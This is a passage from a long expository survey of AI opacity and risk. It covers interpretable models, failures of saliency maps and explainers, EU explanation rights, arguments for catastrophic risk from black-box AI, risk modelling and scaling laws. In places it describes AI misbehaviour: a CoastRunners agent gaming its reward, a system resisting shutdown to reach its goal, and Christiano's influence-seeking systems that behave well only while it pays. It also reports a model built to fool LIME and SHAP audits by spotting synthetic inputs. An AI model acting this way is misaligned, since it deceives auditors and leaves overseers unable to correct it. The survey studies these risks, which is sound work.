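Zittrain answers the comparison by pointing out that each new drug that nobody understands adds more combinations to test, and that in practice doctors discover many of the dangerous ones only after the drugs are on sale. Twenty drugs can form more than a million combinations of two or more, including 190 pairs. Knowing the mechanism greatly reduces the work. Terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, had been on sale for years when doctors found that some patients who also took a common antifungal medicine developed dangerous heart rhythms. Researchers found that the antifungal blocks a liver enzyme that normally breaks down terfenadine. They could then predict which other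 medicines would be dangerous with it, without waiting for more patients to be harmed.

Similarly, a bank can measure how the neural network it uses for lending performs on its own, but not how it will perform next year alongside whatever networks competitors have bought by then. If the bank knew what its network relied on, it could at least make a sensible guess.

### Models that people can read

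Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought much of this debt was unnecessary. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that people should build models that need no separate explanation instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

Her main objection is that such explanations must sometimes be wrong about what the model does, because a simple explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90 percent of the time, one person in ten gets a false account and has no way of knowing it.

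Most people accepted explanations of this kind because they believed that readable models are less accurate. Rudin said that this is often untrue when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts, such as age, income or past convictions. One example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can use more than a hundred pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin and her colleagues used a computer to find a short set of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest.

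Rules this short are also easy to criticise. Anyone can see that they treat young men more harshly than young women, and a defendant can point out that the court has counted his offences wrongly. When a formula is secret and has more than a hundred inputs, a typing error could affect a person's liberty without anybody noticing.

Rudin's team at Duke had another success, closer to the bank example. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked teams to train a black box on real credit records and then explain it. The Duke team ignored the instructions and entered a model that was readable from the start. It sorted the facts about a borrower into ten groups, gave each group a small risk score, and combined the scores. The team found that it was about as accurate as the best black boxes they could train on the same data. A bank using a network like the one described earlier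 might therefore gain very little accuracy from its 7,550 weights compared with a readable model.

Rudin suggested that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. The ban would cover much of lending, sentencing and medical scoring, but not systems that work on raw images, sound or text, where a single pixel or letter means nothing on its own. Nobody has written a set of rules that can do what a chatbot does. Rudin's group built image classifiers that point to the part of a known bird that a new bird resembles, but they still used ordinary neural networks for much of the processing.

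### Explanations that did not depend on the model

The most popular way to explain an image network was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. If a network labels a photograph a bird and the map highlights the bird's outline, the explanation looks convincing. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a simple way to check whether such maps really explain the network's output.

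"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. The test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, beginning with the layer closest to the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that really explained its decisions should have changed completely. Some methods passed, including the simplest one, which shows how much the network's score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, producing maps that looked almost the same even when the upper layers were random.

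In a second test, the researchers trained a network on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the labels. Again, some methods produced much the same maps as they did for a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture and needs no training. People had found the maps persuasive because they neatly outlined the object, but the outline came from the photograph.

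Even a method that passes may not explain much, because a map can show which part of a picture the network uses without showing how the network uses it. Rudin gave the example of a network that correctly recognised a Siberian husky. The map for "husky" highlighted the dog's face, but so did the map for why the picture might show a flute.

LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining decisions based on tables of data, had a different weakness. They explain a decision about a person by inventing many slightly different people and measuring how the model's answers change. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 how a dishonest company could take advantage of this. They built a model that rated real defendants by race alone but applied a harmless rule to invented ones, which it could detect because they often had unrealistic combinations of details. The explanations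 then often listed the harmless factor as the most important and left out race. Failures like these were one reason later researchers tried to identify the working parts inside a network instead of drawing conclusions from its inputs and outputs.

### Legal rights to an explanation

European law had meanwhile begun to require explanations of automated decisions without settling what counted as an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, at Oxford, argued that the regulation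 therefore gave people no such right, but other lawyers disagreed.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit too poor. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data to reach that result.

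The judges also said that handing over a complicated formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. A bank can produce that sort of answer for any network by running it again with different numbers, so the ruling does not force banks to give up black boxes. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

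Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right. It covers listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits, and unlike the GDPR's rule, it can apply when a human makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand that the organisation that used the system give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation could probably do this without knowing how the system reached its output, because the article requires it to explain the system's role in the decision, not its inner workings.

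Article 86 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. But an amendment that came into force that July postponed the rules for the high-risk systems on this list, including the rules that define which systems count as high-risk, so in practice people cannot use the right until 2 December 2027.

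## How the argument differs from misuse and accident scenarios, 2018 to 2026

Legal rights like Article 86 help one person at a time to question one decision. The claim that opaque AI endangers a whole society is much broader, and people have often made it loosely. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, reduced it to four premises for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI:

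1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works.
2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting random ones until they behave as desired, so nobody understands the mechanisms that the finished systems use.
3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted consequences than systems that people understand well.
4. If such systems are powerful, the unwanted consequences may be catastrophic.

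"X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The argument's premises would also support a warning about smaller disasters, such as the collapse of a country's banks.

### Testing the premises

Grace and colleagues doubt the claim about how people develop technology, and give drug development as a counterexample. There are plenty of others. Farmers bred cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century by 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of how they work.

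These cases undermine the word "unprecedented" in Grace and colleagues' summary of the argument, but they barely weaken the rest of it. Steam power even supports the premise that poorly understood systems cause more trouble. When boilers on American steamboats kept exploding in the 1820s and 1830s, some engineers blamed gases forming inside them, until experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia counted against that theory. But unlike a boiler explosion, which killed only people nearby, a flaw in a widely used AI model can affect all its users at once.

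The premise about training is the best supported because it describes how developers make neural networks. It could become false if researchers learned to explain the finished networks.

The premise that opaque systems go wrong more often is harder to assess, and nobody has measured how much danger opacity adds on average. The premise is plausible if everything else is equal. Hospital researchers caught a model's misleading rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients because they could read it. But everything else is rarely equal, and people often choose an opaque system because it makes fewer mistakes than the readable one. A convincing explanation can also lead doctors into a deadly mistake, as it did with the heart drugs of the 1980s.

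That gap matters because, as Grace and colleagues point out in another counterargument, a risk can be unusually high for a technology and still be very small. If a well-understood system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and opacity makes this a hundred times more likely, the chance becomes one in ten million, which most people would accept. If the chance was one in a thousand to begin with, it becomes one in ten. The four premises give neither the starting chance nor the multiplier, so they cannot show which case applies.

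They also leave out reliance. A powerful system that nobody understands does limited harm if people notice its errors and stop using it. A rough formula for the harm from a faulty system is

$$H = n \times r \times h \times T$$

where $n$ is the number of decisions it makes each day, $r$ the share that are harmful, $h$ the harm from each, and $T$ the number of days before somebody notices and puts a stop to it. Suppose the bank's network decides 1,000 applications a day and wrongly refuses 1 percent of them. If loan officers catch the problem in ten days, it has harmed 100 people. If the officers have left and nobody checks for three years, it has harmed almost 11,000. Opacity can raise $r$ and $T$, and reliance raises $n$ and $T$, so together they can do far more damage than either does alone.

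The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that people will come to rely on such systems so heavily that they cannot check them or do without them. But institutions mostly come to depend on things that have worked, so heavy reliance is some evidence that a system is reliable. The danger lies in conditions its record doesn't cover, such as the bank's first recession.

### A biological weapon and a badly specified goal

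In the best-known misuse scenario, AI helps a small group make and release a biological weapon. For this to happen, somebody must want to kill many people, a model must give them help they could not get elsewhere, they must succeed in the laboratory, and the weapon must work. If each of these four steps had a one in ten chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four happening would be one in 10,000. Halving the chance of any one step would halve the total.

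Researchers can also test the steps separately. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an exercise, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. The model made little difference to how workable their plans were. This was evidence against the scenario, at least for the models of the time, but it did not hold for later ones. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

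In the standard accident scenario, a capable system pursues a goal its makers specified badly. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat crashed into others and caught fire, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

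Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained that if a goal leaves out something people care about, a system optimising that goal will often push that thing to an extreme, because the goal does not penalise this. In the catastrophic version, the system controls something more important than a toy boat and resists correction because it could not reach its goal if somebody switched it off. Opacity makes a wrong goal harder to notice in time, but the danger does not depend on it. Wiener's machine for launching nuclear weapons did not need to be opaque to be dangerous, and everyone could see what the boat was doing and why.

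| | Help with a biological weapon | A badly specified goal | Opaque systems and reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be true | Somebody wants to cause mass deaths, and a model gives them help they could not get elsewhere | A capable system pursues a goal that leaves out something important, and people fail to correct it | People depend on systems that they cannot predict or explain well enough to catch serious errors |
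| What would count against it | Teams with a model do no better than teams without one, in planning or in the laboratory | Systems keep to what their makers meant, even in unfamiliar conditions | Forecasts of serious failures prove accurate, or institutions regularly catch errors early and manage without the system |
| Main safeguards | Filters on what a model will answer, security against theft of the model, screening of DNA orders, vaccines | Better measures of success in training, tests for unwanted behaviour, an off switch that works | Interpretability research, readable models where they exist, trained staff and fallback systems |

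These safeguards do not replace one another. A filter that blocks questions about viruses does not help anyone trace a lender's errors. Some safeguards also conflict. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study how it works, which may make it less opaque, but it also lets anyone with a copy train the safeguards out of it, which helps people who want to misuse it.

### Dangers with no culprit and no fault

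Several writers have described harm that requires neither misuse nor a malfunction, and their arguments are easily confused with the one about opacity. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the category of structural risk in 2019, they objected that talk of misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step in a chain of causes. One of their examples was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side knowing that the other could still strike back after an attack. If AI made it easy to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, a country might fear losing its weapons and be tempted to fire first in a crisis. This danger doesn't depend on the AI being unpredictable or unexplainable, and it increases as the detection systems work better.

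Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, told two stories in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. In one, society uses AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure. For example, a police force that wants less crime trains its systems to reduce reported crime and complaints, and the systems eventually find ways to hide failures and discourage people from complaining. People could predict this in outline, but Christiano expected them to gradually lose the ability to understand what was happening well enough to correct it. The later stages of the story therefore depend on incomprehensibility.

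Christiano's other story depends on opacity from the start. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as that gained them influence. If developers could read a system's aims from its weights, they would reject such systems. Since they can't, the systems spread through the economy until a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, puts many of them in conditions they weren't trained for. Their failures then set off further failures faster than people can respond.

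The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, in which a single event such as a takeover by a superintelligence ends human control, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms wear society down until an ordinary shock is enough to break it. Her example, the "perfect storm MISTER", combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each of these is familiar and fairly predictable, so a catastrophe requires only that people fail to foresee how they will combine, much as at Three Mile Island. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed the academic literature and similarly found that large-scale harms to society tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source.

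*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, depends least on AI being unpredictable. They argue that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them reasonably content, whereas one funded by oil can often ignore them. If AI does most of the work, people lose this leverage, and strikes and boycotts lose much of their force. This could happen even with systems that are completely transparent and do exactly what their owners ask, although opacity would make it worse, because citizens cannot easily challenge an official decision that nobody can explain.

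Like gradual disempowerment, Altman's worry about society veering off course involves no malice and no obvious fault, but he also stressed that people would not understand the models they relied on.

### Can anything count against it?

Critics complain that the argument never specifies how the disaster would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes this complaint about warnings of AI catastrophe in general, which are mostly vague and leave out the steps from today's systems to the disaster.

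A vague prediction is less likely to be proved wrong. "The bank's network will wrongly refuse self-employed applicants next year" could easily turn out false. "An opaque system will someday do something terrible" is more likely to be true because it covers that case and many others, but it could not be refuted by any number of years without such an event.

Defenders can reply that engineers accept similar reasoning elsewhere. An inspector may refuse to open a bridge of a new design until somebody has tested it, without first working out which bolt will fail. This is a fair point about who should have to provide evidence, but it isn't evidence for the argument itself. A better reply would be a specific prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, defenders might predict that within five years an opaque system in wide use will cause more than a billion dollars in losses in a way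 its operators had not listed beforehand, and that they will need more than a month to find the cause. If this didn't happen, the argument would be weaker.

The most important thing to test may be whether people can recover from AI failures. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests, and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and much less about values.

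Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun agree about what AI can do now, and both would consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and thinks people will develop countermeasures, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster, unlike a hacked computer, offers no second chance. Evidence about ordinary failures can help show how quickly people notice and repair them, but not what would happen after a failure too big to repair.

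### Other things that nobody understands

A different objection is that the argument applies to much more than AI. Nobody can fully explain a doctor's judgement or a national economy, yet society depends on both. If relying on things nobody can fully explain were enough to cause disaster, it should have happened long ago.

Relying on things that few people understand has sometimes caused harm, as in the financial crisis of 2008. Investors and regulators had relied on ratings of complicated mortgage securities that few of them had examined, and the losses spread around the world. The objection that society already relies on opaque experts works better as a reply to people who think opacity alone is alarming. Doctors are opaque, but patients and hospitals have long experience of how doctors fail, and a single doctor can see only so many patients.

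Doctors also make different mistakes from each other. If two doctors each miss one tumour in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same tumour only once in 10,000 cases, so a second opinion is very valuable. If the hospital replaces them with two copies of a network that has the same error rate, and both copies give the same answer to the same scan, the second opinion adds nothing and the hospital misses one tumour in a hundred. Real doctors gain less than this from consulting each other, because some scans are hard for everybody. But society has survived its reliance on opaque people partly because they make different mistakes, and this protection shrinks when thousands of institutions use a handful of models.

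### A danger in itself, or something that worsens others

Some researchers accept all of this and still deny that opacity is a risk of its own. The classification by Uuk and colleagues supports them, because it lists opaque networks among the sources that contribute to large-scale risks. Based on 86 academic papers, it identifies 50 such sources and 13 categories of risk, including loss of control, damage to democracy and economic disruption.

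A survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, shows the same disagreement. They questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The survey had three rounds and covered 24 risks, including lack of transparency or interpretability. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030.

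More experts claimed to know about lack of transparency than about any other risk (163 of 272), but most of them did not rank it near the top. The five risks they rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Each expert also chose the three of the 24 risks that worried them most, and lack of transparency was not among the five chosen most often. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random choices.

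Still, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. That is very high for a risk outside the top five. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a danger tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

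One expert wrote that lack of transparency was not a risk "with meaningful societal implications in itself", because other items on the list better captured any harm it led to. Another had ranked it among their top three because without interpretability nobody can tell whether a model is lying, and because a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail in unfamiliar cases. A health sector expert wrote that doctors cannot check or dispute a diagnosis they don't understand.

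A further comment wrongly blamed black-box systems for the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. The software that pushed the aircraft's noses down was an ordinary hand-written program that relied on a single sensor. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals, and the pilots could not work out in time what their aircraft was doing, although its designers could have explained it.

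The comment closest to the full argument appeared under a different heading, risks from many AI systems interacting. Its writer expected people to lose track of millions of AI agents while depending on them too heavily to "just turn it off" and find the fault. The writer compared this to releasing an invasive species and hoping it would do good.

If a questionnaire makes experts put each danger under one label, its results will tend to understate a danger that works by making others worse. Few people die directly of high blood pressure, for example, so it would rank low on a list of immediate causes of death, but doctors treat it early because it leads to so many strokes and heart attacks. If opacity makes most of the 13 risks in the taxonomy somewhat worse, reducing it could do more good than eliminating one of them, though nobody has shown that the effect is that large. The critics are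 still right that this makes opacity a reason to worry more about other dangers, and that listing it separately risks counting the same harm twice.

In the survey, "overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have named some risks as top concerns simply because those risks were on their minds, or that the severity scale missed part of what worried them. They also note that the scale's thresholds may be easier to picture for an attack than for a gradual change in society, which would put the argument about reliance at a disadvantage.

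### Ordinary safety engineering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed case that society can manage opaque AI by familiar means. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. New abilities may arrive quickly, but hospitals, banks and governments adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious damage, which gives people time to learn from small failures.

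Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control a system without understanding its inner workings or approving its every action. A company can give it access only to what it needs, monitor it, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. The five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash worked this way. They also doubt that an AI would cause a disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal, because a system that interpreted instructions so foolishly would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. They are more concerned about inequality, concentrated power and similar harms to society.

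Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the bank. It could test the network on small loans, cap its total lending and send unusual applications to a person. But these measures work only if people keep using them. A bank under pressure from competitors may raise the cap after every good year and lay off the people who reviewed the unusual cases. Good performance on small tasks is also weak evidence about failures that appear only when many institutions use similar systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends heavily on their forecast of slow adoption, so it would be much weaker if institutions handed over important decisions within a few years.

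Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, took up a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They thought that AI developers were testing selectively and seldom made a serious attempt to map the ways AI could cause harm. The method breaks a disaster down into smaller failures. If a reactor loses its cooling only when two pumps both fail, and each fails independently once in 1,000 times, the chance is one in a million. If both pumps also share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 times, the chance is about a hundred times higher. The method works because engineers know which parts depend on which. Nobody can map these dependencies inside a large language model, though they can map them for the people, filters and backups around it.

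Touzet and colleagues examined five fields that combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against outcomes society will not accept: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They think developers can adapt these fields' methods of estimation to AI, although AI risk modelling is still in its infancy and has little data to draw on. Firm guarantees face a further obstacle, because they depend on knowing how a design works. Touzet and colleagues want developers to model risks in detail now, and researchers to look for kinds of AI whose safety people can prove. On this view, ordinary engineering can reduce the danger from opaque systems, but today's models cannot provide the guarantees needed against the worst outcomes.

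### Numbers for scenarios that nobody has listed

A risk modeller normally asks what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Touzet and colleagues point out that most published work on AI risk instead measures what models can do. A high score on a virology test is evidence of one possible cause of harm, but it is not an estimate of how many people will die.

Carpenter and colleagues think the biggest difficulty is working out what could happen, before anything can be measured. They contrast AI with medicines. A regulator who fears that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, and only needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, nobody has a full list of the possible harms.

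To show why this matters, they start from a simple model that insurers use for total losses over a period $t$:

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

$N(t)$ is the number of harmful events and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. If a bank averages two computer failures a year, at an average cost of $3 million each, it should expect to lose $30 million over five years. Both averages come from past failures. If a kind of event has never happened, the insurer has to estimate the averages from a description of it, which doesn't exist if nobody has thought of the event. Leaving such events out of the sum amounts to assuming they will cost nothing. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones the Lucretius problem.

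Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind they have not yet seen. If an ecologist catches 100 insects, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, there is roughly a 20 percent chance that the next insect will belong to a new species. The mathematician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, crediting the idea to Turing. It might help a company roughly estimate how often to expect new kinds of minor AI failure. It is little help with rare catastrophes, because the sample contains none of them, and because developers replace models so often that next year's failures may come from a quite different system.

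Carpenter and colleagues propose to lengthen the list deliberately, following an example from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has happened, but insurers can count the buildings and workers in its path. For AI, one team would regularly write equally detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Every round would add some events that had not been imagined before.

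Keeping the teams apart matters because vivid details make a story more convincing, even though each one makes it less likely to happen exactly as told. Carpenter and colleagues expect the estimates to calm some fears as well as raise others, since a frightening idea may look improbable once someone has to spell out every step. The process cannot show how much is missing from the list, but if the writers are still finding scenarios as harmful as the earlier ones after many rounds, the list is probably far from complete.

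## Predicting what larger models will be able to do, 2020 to 2026

People could more easily list the ways AI could cause harm if they knew what next year's models will be able to do. Since 2020, developers have been able to forecast quite accurately how well a new language model will predict text on average.

### The formula for average error

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2, its error on that token is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69. The average error per token over a large amount of text is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity.

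In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. A formula for such a curve is called a scaling law. One of theirs was

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, or parameters, and $N_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the researchers fitted to their measurements, about $8.8\times10^{13}$ and 0.076. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.99 for 10 billion and 1.67 for 100 billion, so each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 16 percent. Put another way, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 9 percent to 14 and then to 19. Similar formulas cover the amount of data and computing power, and developers have to increase all three together or the improvement stalls.

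In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the first formulas, showing that developers had been building models too large for the data they trained them on. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on more than four times as much text, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same computing power. The basic approach still worked, and in 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

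### Predictable averages and surprising abilities

A developer who knows what loss the next model will reach still doesn't know what it will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that large models typically combine predictable loss with unpredictable capabilities, and compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Any one task makes up a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average loss changes smoothly.

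Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 percent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 percent right. Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, while the full model scored 60 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

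Language models can also have abilities that, unlike arithmetic, nobody has thought to test for. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues asked models to predict which defendants would commit another crime, although they think no one should use language models for this purpose. They used real cases from Broward County, Florida, where COMPAS, a secret scoring program used by American courts, had rated the defendants. The models read short descriptions that earlier researchers had written for human volunteers.

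The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, against 66 percent for COMPAS. Both did only modestly better than predicting that nobody would reoffend, which would have been right about 55 percent of the time. Bias also increased with model size. Among people who did not reoffend, the largest model wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.5 times as often as white ones when the description left out race, and 2.21 times as often when it included race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although COMPAS made more of these errors about both groups.

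Nobody had trained the models to judge defendants. But accuracy and bias both grew fairly steadily with model size, so anyone who had tested smaller models on the task could have predicted both. The experiment is better evidence that developers overlook abilities than that abilities are impossible to forecast.

Ganguli and colleagues think that predictable gains in average performance encourage companies to build larger models, while unpredictable performance on specific tasks makes it hard to foresee what will happen when people use them. A company can use a scaling law to estimate how much it must spend to reach a given loss, and a lower loss usually means better performance across many tasks. A search company can profit from that without knowing which searches will improve, even if some users still get dangerous answers to medical questions.

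There is less evidence about motives. In the year or two after GPT-3 appeared, companies in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel announced models of a similar size. That fits the theory, but the companies may just have been copying a successful product. Ganguli and colleagues were at least well placed to know why companies build such models, because they worked at Anthropic, which was building them.

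### Whether the jumps are real

Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers had suggested that this might be because it was designed to process text only from left to right. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, did better than chance.

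Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, at Stanford, replied in 2023 that harsh scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability

$$p^{10}$$

The model gets about 0.1 percent of answers right when $p$ is 0.5, 11 percent when $p$ is 0.8, and 60 percent when $p$ is 0.95. The model has improved steadily, but a graph of its scores stays almost flat and then rises sharply. A short test makes the jump look even more sudden, because a model that gets 0.1 percent of answers right has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions and so appears to have no ability at all.

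Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jumps mostly became gradual improvements. The same reasoning largely explains the addition results. If every sum had a three-digit answer and the errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would have risen from under 22 percent to 43 percent and then 93 percent.

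This explains the graphs well, but it doesn't settle whether people can foresee a useful ability. A person who asks for a sum, a bank account number or a working program needs all of it to be right, so the harsh score is often the one that matters. That score is also hard to forecast from the smooth curve, because a small error in predicting accuracy per token becomes a large error in predicting whole answers. For a ten-token answer, someone who expects 0.90 per token when the model reaches 0.95 will forecast 35 percent correct answers instead of 60. On a task with a hundred steps, a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time at 0.95 per step and 37 percent of the time at 0.99.

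A forecaster also has to choose the task and a suitable smooth measure before the large model exists, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs afterwards. Some jumps may also remain under smooth measures. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI reported that models did no better than chance on several tests until their loss fell below a certain level, even when smooth measures were used.

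In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability to do it appear at a smaller model size. From the pattern, they could predict when the ability would appear without the extra training. The method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as the small ones. This gives useful warning, but the range is much smaller than the factor of ten thousand over which OpenAI predicted loss.

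### Trends that reverse

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, so even the direction of a trend can mislead. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, which received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, but larger ones were more likely to correct it, probably because they had learned more firmly how the sentence should read.

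In another winning task, the model saw examples in which good bets had won and bad bets had lost, then had to judge a good bet that had lost or a bad one that had won. Larger models increasingly judged the bet by its result, but OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed this trend. The trend also reversed on several other tasks when researchers tested PaLM. These reversals show that a clear trend across several model sizes can be a poor guide to the next size. McKenzie and colleagues awarded no grand or second prizes because no entry met the criteria, so the contest is not evidence that larger models are generally worse.

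### Errors where people do not expect them

Users also predict what a chatbot can do each time they decide whether a question is easy enough to trust it with. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested how reliable this judgment is for several generations of models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting data, and asked people how hard the questions were.

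The models made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder. But the larger models had improved mainly on hard questions and still failed some easy ones, so people could not rely on the answers at any level of difficulty. The newer models also avoided questions less often, and gave confident wrong answers to many that earlier models had evaded. People who checked the answers accepted wrong ones as right roughly 10 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the task.

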